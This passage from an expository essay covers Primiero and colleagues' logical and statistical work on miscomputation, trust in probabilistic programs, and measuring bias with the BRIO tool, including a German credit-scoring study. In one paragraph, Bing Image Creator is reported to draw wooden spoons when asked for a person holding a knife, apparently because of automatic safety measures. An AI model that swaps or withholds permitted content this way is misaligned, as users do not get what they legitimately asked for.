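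Buda and colleagues conclude that an unforeseen use of a system is not in itself an error. A "pragmatic miscomputation" occurs only when the system permits a use that its specification explicitly forbids. This definition fits Excel art well, but it oddly implies that the original outbreak of the virus was not a miscomputation, since by their own account no specification had at first excluded de Guzman's use. The victims were users too, and they would probably disagree. The theory could take account of their demands, but the definition refers only to the specification.

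In a 2026 article listed on PhilPeople, de Haas still defends the view that a program's function should reflect the effect its designer intended.

### Errors in machine learning

Machine learning makes the specification harder to find. Nobody writes down in advance how a face-recognition model should tell one face from another, since the model learns to do this from examples. Buda and colleagues therefore examine the model together with its training. The system consists of a training sample, a training engine (the process that adjusts the model to the sample) and the learned model, and only the learned model lacks a specification of its own.

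An *error of design* lies in the sample or the engine, and can be either a mistake or a failure in the earlier sense. It is a mistake to combine a measure of error with an output layer that violates its mathematical assumptions, and a failure to leave out a necessary setting. Similarly, inconsistent data are a mistake and incomplete data are a failure.

An *error of prediction* is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth. Buda and colleagues consider such errors inevitable and give two reasons. Write the true label as

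*Y* = *F*(*X*) + ε

where *X* is what the model can observe, *F* is the real relation between *X* and the label, and ε is the effect of everything the model cannot observe. Training yields only an approximation of *F*, because the examples are limited. Even a model that had *F* exactly would still miss ε. Some prediction errors look bizarre to people, as when changes too small to see made a good image classifier label a panda a gibbon.

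An *error of justification* is a right answer for the wrong reason. In one experiment, a model learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. It could perform well on similar pictures but would be unreliable on pictures taken in summer. This kind of error recalls Primiero's early distinction between information and knowledge, since a correct output may still lack the grounds needed to assert it. Buda and colleagues recommend treating predictions as judgments that still need checking.

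They then add two kinds of error that depend on users. An *implementation miscomputation* occurs when some part of the system, from the training sample to the output, badly implements the designer's intentions. An *instruction miscomputation* occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or already knows. Detecting the first kind involves comparing the outputs with an ideal unbiased distribution if the concern is fairness, or with the real world if the concern is accuracy. These two standards can give different results. If most nurses in a country are women, a generator that draws equal numbers of male and female nurses may be right by the first standard and wrong by the second, so somebody has to choose a standard before calling the result an error.

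Buda and colleagues applied these categories to Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They ran 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025, asking for "a person holding" a spoon, a fork or a knife. The published spoon and fork pictures are realistic and show a mix of genders and races. The knife pictures are cartoons of male characters, including a tomato, and all of them hold a wooden spoon instead of a knife. Adding "in the kitchen" to the request made the pictures realistic again, but the gender balance was still uneven. Buda and colleagues suspect that automatic measures against violent or biased images spoiled the knife pictures, and that mentioning a kitchen made those measures unnecessary.

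The test cannot support much of this. The article shows four pictures per request, selected from the 64 runs, and reports that the other results were "comparable" without counting them. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce four men one time in sixteen, and one that drew men 80% of the time would produce an even split about 15% of the time. The claim that left-handed people appear about as often as in real life has even weaker support, because at that rate eight spoon and fork pictures should contain roughly one left-handed person. The explanation is also a guess about how one company's product works internally, which the researchers could not inspect.

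The knife pictures establish an instruction miscomputation, since one picture of a wooden spoon is enough to show that the user did not get the knife. Establishing unfairness requires counting many outputs and comparing them with a standard.

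## Trust, bias and fairness in AI systems

Since about 2021, Primiero has worked on how to compare a program's observed outputs with a stated standard. This work grew out of his earlier interest in trust between agents, which at first did not involve AI or probability.

### From software packages to opaque programs

In Primiero's earlier logics, trust is a consistency check. An agent compares new information with what it already holds and accepts it if the two do not conflict. If they do, the agent can reject the new information, which Primiero calls distrust, or accept it and revise what it held before, which he calls mistrust. For example, if a user wants to install a program that cannot run alongside one already on the computer, refusing the new program is distrust, and removing the old one so that the new one can be installed is mistrust.

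Primiero and his co-authors applied these logics to software management, to a protocol for vehicles that exchange messages and rate one another's reliability, and to the assessment of online sources (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero 2022, *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*). But consistency is a weak test, since a careful liar can pass it. It is also of little use for a program whose output varies by chance. If a coin-tossing program returns heads, the result is consistent with the program being either fair or biased.

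Primiero turned to AI around 2020, when he joined a group at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study working on medical expert systems, programs that advise doctors. In 2021 he and Fabio D'Asaro published a first proof system for probabilistic programs. Another paper that year dealt with "explaining agents", transparent programs that imitate an opaque one so that people can understand it. The BEWARE workshops on bias, ethical AI, explainability and logic began in 2022, and Primiero co-edited the proceedings of the second, held in Rome in November 2023.

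The largest project was BRIO, which the Italian research ministry funded. According to the University of Milan, its aims included analysing opacity, bias and risk, and finding a way to combine symbolic logic with current statistical techniques. Primiero explains the approach in a chapter of Marinucci's collection *Spiegabilità e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025). He asks when people can trust the results of a system that stays opaque, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to analyse, whereas researchers in explainable AI usually ask what properties make a system transparent.

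### How TPTND works

TPTND, the proof system in the article by D'Asaro and colleagues, developed from the 2021 version and appeared in a journal in 2025. It keeps the *a* : *A* notation of constructive type theory, but the term *a* is a process, such as a program, instead of a proof, and the type *A* is one of its possible outputs.

The system has three basic kinds of statement. One gives the theoretical probability of an output, for example that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5. Another gives the expected probability of that output over a number of runs, which is again 0.5 for a fair coin, whether one tosses it ten times or a hundred. The third records what happened:

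Δ ⊢ *toss*₁₀₀ : *Heads*₆₂/₁₀₀

This line means that 100 runs of the program *toss* produced heads 62 times. Δ is the context, which here is a list of assumptions about probabilities. If nobody knows how the program works, Δ can allow every probability to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

To judge the program, one needs another context, Γ, which describes how it ought to behave. The rule for trust then has three premises:

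- Γ gives the output a probability *a*.
- In *n* runs, the program produced the output with frequency *f*.
- The gap |*a* − *f*| is no larger than a threshold ε(*n*), which depends on the number of runs.

These allow one to conclude Trust(*u*ₙ : α_*f*), where *u* is the program and α the output. If the gap exceeds the threshold, one concludes UTrust, which corresponds to distrust in the older logics.

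Suppose the expected probability of heads is 0.5 and the threshold for *n* runs is the half-width of a 95% interval, roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). After 50 runs the threshold is 0.139, so any frequency between 0.361 and 0.639 is acceptable, and an observed 0.62 passes. After 100 runs the threshold is 0.098 and the acceptable range is 0.402 to 0.598, so a frequency of 0.62 fails.

D'Asaro and colleagues do not fix the threshold, which they say depends on the application. They mention this kind of interval as one option, but their examples check whether the expected probability falls inside an exact binomial interval around the observed frequency. The exact interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.75 for 31 heads in 50 tosses, and from about 0.52 to 0.72 for 62 in 100, so both kinds of interval lead to the same verdicts.

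A verdict can also change from distrust to trust as evidence accumulates. In one example, a die of unknown origin shows a five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval is 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes 1/6, so the die should not be trusted as fair. Another 20 throws give only three fives, bringing the total to 8 in 30. The interval is now 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the die can be trusted as fair.

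Trust in this sense can be established with very little data. After a single toss that lands heads, the exact interval runs from 0.025 to 1, so the rule already licenses trust in the coin. Much like the consistency check in the older logics, the rule detects conflict with an expectation, and the absence of conflict means little until the sample is large. D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the observed frequency approaches the true probability as the runs continue. They also write that a larger sample can make the chance of a wrong verdict arbitrarily small. This is true of the chance that a bad program passes, but if the interval stays at 95%, a program that behaves exactly as expected will still fail up to about one time in twenty, however many runs one collects.

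The trust rule is an ordinary hypothesis test, but the proof system also has rules for combining processes. If one die shows a one with probability 2/3 and an independent die shows a two with probability 1/6, a derivation gives 1/9 for the pair, which one can then compare with how often the pair occurs. The finished proof also lists the assumptions behind the verdict. A coin that lands heads once in ten tosses is untrustworthy as a fair coin but trustworthy as one with a 0.3 chance of heads, and the derivation shows which probability of heads the test assumed.

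*A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) works at a lower level than TPTND. It represents the program itself as an executable term, whereas TPTND starts from a description of the program's probabilities.

### Measuring bias with the BRIO tool

The BRIO tool applies the same general idea to groups of people, using only a model's inputs and outputs. The user names one or more sensitive attributes, such as gender, and the tool either compares the model's behaviour with an ideal distribution or compares how the model treats different groups.

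Both comparisons yield a distance between probability distributions. For a comparison with an ideal, the tool uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

where *P* is the ideal distribution, *Q* the observed one, and the sum runs over the possible outputs *x*. This measure is asymmetric, which suits a case where one distribution is the standard for the other. Between two groups neither is the standard, so the tool uses a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the average *M* of the two distributions, measures how far each is from *M*, and averages the results. The value is 0 if the model treats the groups identically and 1 if their outcomes never overlap.

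The Jensen–Shannon divergence is small even for differences that most people would notice. If a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women, it is only about 0.008. The tool therefore needs a threshold above which it reports a possible violation. The user can set the threshold or let the tool compute it. A computed threshold is stricter when the user asks for rigour, when the attribute divides people into many groups, and when the groups are large.

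After a warning, the tool can repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as men and women with similar savings. If the gap disappears, savings may explain it. Someone still has to decide whether savings are a legitimate reason for treating people differently. If women have smaller savings because employers underpaid them, the check will make an unfair result look acceptable.

A further module combines the results into one figure for risk, which here means the risk of unfair treatment. Each test contributes the sum, over all the comparisons that broke the threshold, of

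*q* × ∛ε × ∛*e* × *w*

where *q* is the share of people involved, ε the threshold, *e* the amount by which the divergence exceeded it, and *w* a weight. The weight depends on whether the user cares more about group fairness, where discrimination on gender alone is the gravest kind, or about individual fairness, where it is worse to treat two people differently when they match in nearly everything but gender. The cube roots stop very small numbers from vanishing in the product, but they also flatten differences. An excess eight times as large only doubles a comparison's contribution.

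### The credit-scoring study

*Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the tool on the German Credit Dataset, a common public benchmark of 1,000 records. Each record has 20 variables, such as age, employment and credit history, and a label for whether the person defaulted. Coraglia and colleagues trained a scoring model on these records and counted a score of 550 or more as good. The model separated good from bad payers fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

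The study tested gender, age in four bands, and whether the person was a foreign worker. In the records, women, younger people and foreign workers had worse default outcomes. So the study computed the tool's scores, which the article calls hazard values, for both the data and the model, to check whether the model added to the unfairness already in the data.

| Attribute | Hazard in the data | Hazard in the model's output | Change |
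|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | up 37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | up 53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | down 32% |

The overall risk was 0.00566 for the data and 0.00584 for the model. Coraglia and colleagues conclude from this small difference that the model is "sufficiently fair", though they point out the larger gap for age. The breakdown is less reassuring, because the model's output was more skewed than the data on gender and age. The total hardly changed because the output was less skewed on nationality, which does not help a young woman whom the model turned down.

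The nationality result is also the least reliable of the three, because the tool returned a warning that some of the subgroups it needed were empty. The study gives no margins of error, which is surprising because in Primiero's logic every verdict depends on the sample size. Coraglia and colleagues do say that the risk figure can be fully understood only by comparing it with those for other models, datasets or cut-off scores.

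They made one such comparison between cut-offs. Neither profit nor unfairness rose or fell steadily as the cut-off changed, and a cut-off of about 620 seemed to balance the two well. The profit estimate rests on a rough assumption that a fifth of the credit at risk would be lost, so a bank could not simply adopt that cut-off. But the comparison does show that a lender's choice of cut-off affects fairness as well as profit.

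### Copies and counterfactuals

A system can be trustworthy for one output and not for another. In the chapter in Marinucci's collection, Primiero gives the example of a die that behaves fairly for the number five but not for six, and says that one would want a verdict on the whole die, preferably in degrees. Reaching such verdicts is one of the tasks of SMARTEST (Simulation of Probabilistic Systems for the Age of the Digital Twin). A digital twin is a computer model that tracks a real object or process, and the project studies what makes one system a copy, replica or counterpart of another, according to LUCI Lab's *SMARTEST Final Workshop* (2026). Developers often train the same model on different data, or different models on the same data. In 2025 Primiero and Leonardo Ceragioli, a logician at Milan, worked on the related problem of whether a copy made this way inherits the trustworthiness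 of the original.

Ceragioli and Primiero also turned to causal tests of fairness, on which they were due to speak at BRIO's closing conference, according to the programme in the University of Milan's *Final research meeting* (2025). The BRIO tool can detect that a lender refuses more women than men, but it cannot determine whether a particular woman would have got the loan had she been a man, which is what counterfactual fairness requires. Changing only the gender in her record is not enough to test this, because her gender may also have affected her job and income. The test needs a theory of what causes what, which people can also disagree about.

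### Who chooses the standard?

All these methods measure distance from a standard that somebody has to supply. An example from D'Asaro and colleagues shows this with a closed program that shortlists job applicants. If three of the ten people on the shortlist are women, the program passes when the standard is the Italian population but fails when it is a population that is 70% women. With 30 people on the list, the program meets the Italian standard with anywhere from 10 to 21 women. One might reasonably object that the comparison should instead be with the people who applied.

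An opaque AI system has no usable specification to serve as the standard, so Primiero substitutes a second, transparent model of how the system ought to behave given the same inputs. Building that model takes ethical and political imagination. A community has to state which values it regards as inalienable before using the system, since in his view fairness should be a condition of using AI rather than a hoped-for result.

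Primiero argues that developers are responsible for building a fair system, but someone else should verify that they have done so. He sees the choice of who verifies as mainly political. In his view, the European Union's AI Act goes further than rules elsewhere in giving this role to the legislator.

This answer rightly leaves the decision to a community, because no theorem can determine how many women should be on a shortlist. But it leaves open who belongs to the community and what happens when its members disagree, as they usually will. A bank, its customers and its regulator could each write down a transparent model and reach three different verdicts on the same software. The tool also lets users avoid specifying a model by computing the reference distribution automatically from the input data. Users who choose that option accept the existing inequalities recorded in the data as part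 of the standard.

The end of the chapter is more openly political than most of Primiero's writing. He describes formal methods as a way to resist algorithmic control, and wants people to judge technology by equality and social justice as well as efficiency. The same concern appears in the title of *Justice at the Core of a New AI Paradigm* (Primiero, 2025), published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 31 October 2025.

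That article is probably a reply to the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli. In *Environmental Intelligence*, Leonelli (2025) objects to the long tradition of treating AI as an attempt to mechanise human ingenuity and so escape the limits of nature. She proposes developing digital technology to sustain and enhance life on the planet. Her article appeared in the same journal as Primiero's, with 13 commentaries (Anand, 2025). Primiero's article is eight pages long and was published in the same issue and on the same date as Williamson's *Environmental Intelligence: Context and Rhetoric* (2025), which, judging by its title, is clearly a response to her.

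Primiero has since returned to the question of responsibility. In *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026) want to divide responsibility for what a system does among its users and quantify each one's share. They also require every output to have a responsible user. This requirement would prevent a company from blaming the algorithm, but it fits poorly with de Haas and Houkes's point that some software faults are impossible to foresee.

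### MIRAI

Primiero's company, MIRAI, is now developing the BRIO method and tool. According to the University of Milan's *Spin-Offs* page, MIRAI verifies, controls and supervises machine-learning systems, especially for fairness, bias and transparency. Greta Coraglia, the first author of the credit study and a co-founder of MIRAI, says she began working there in March 2024. According to her CV (Coraglia, 2025), the company helps public and private organisations comply with regulation.

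Primiero therefore has a commercial interest in laws that require outside checks on AI, and in BRIO's measures being accepted as a way to carry out those checks. Four of the credit study's seven authors, including Primiero, list MIRAI as an affiliation, and two others work for CRIF, a credit-information company. They disclose these ties on the first page. The tool's code is open source and the dataset is public, so a sceptic can repeat the calculations. It is harder to check whether a model is "sufficiently fair", and MIRAI's clients will have an interest in the answer.
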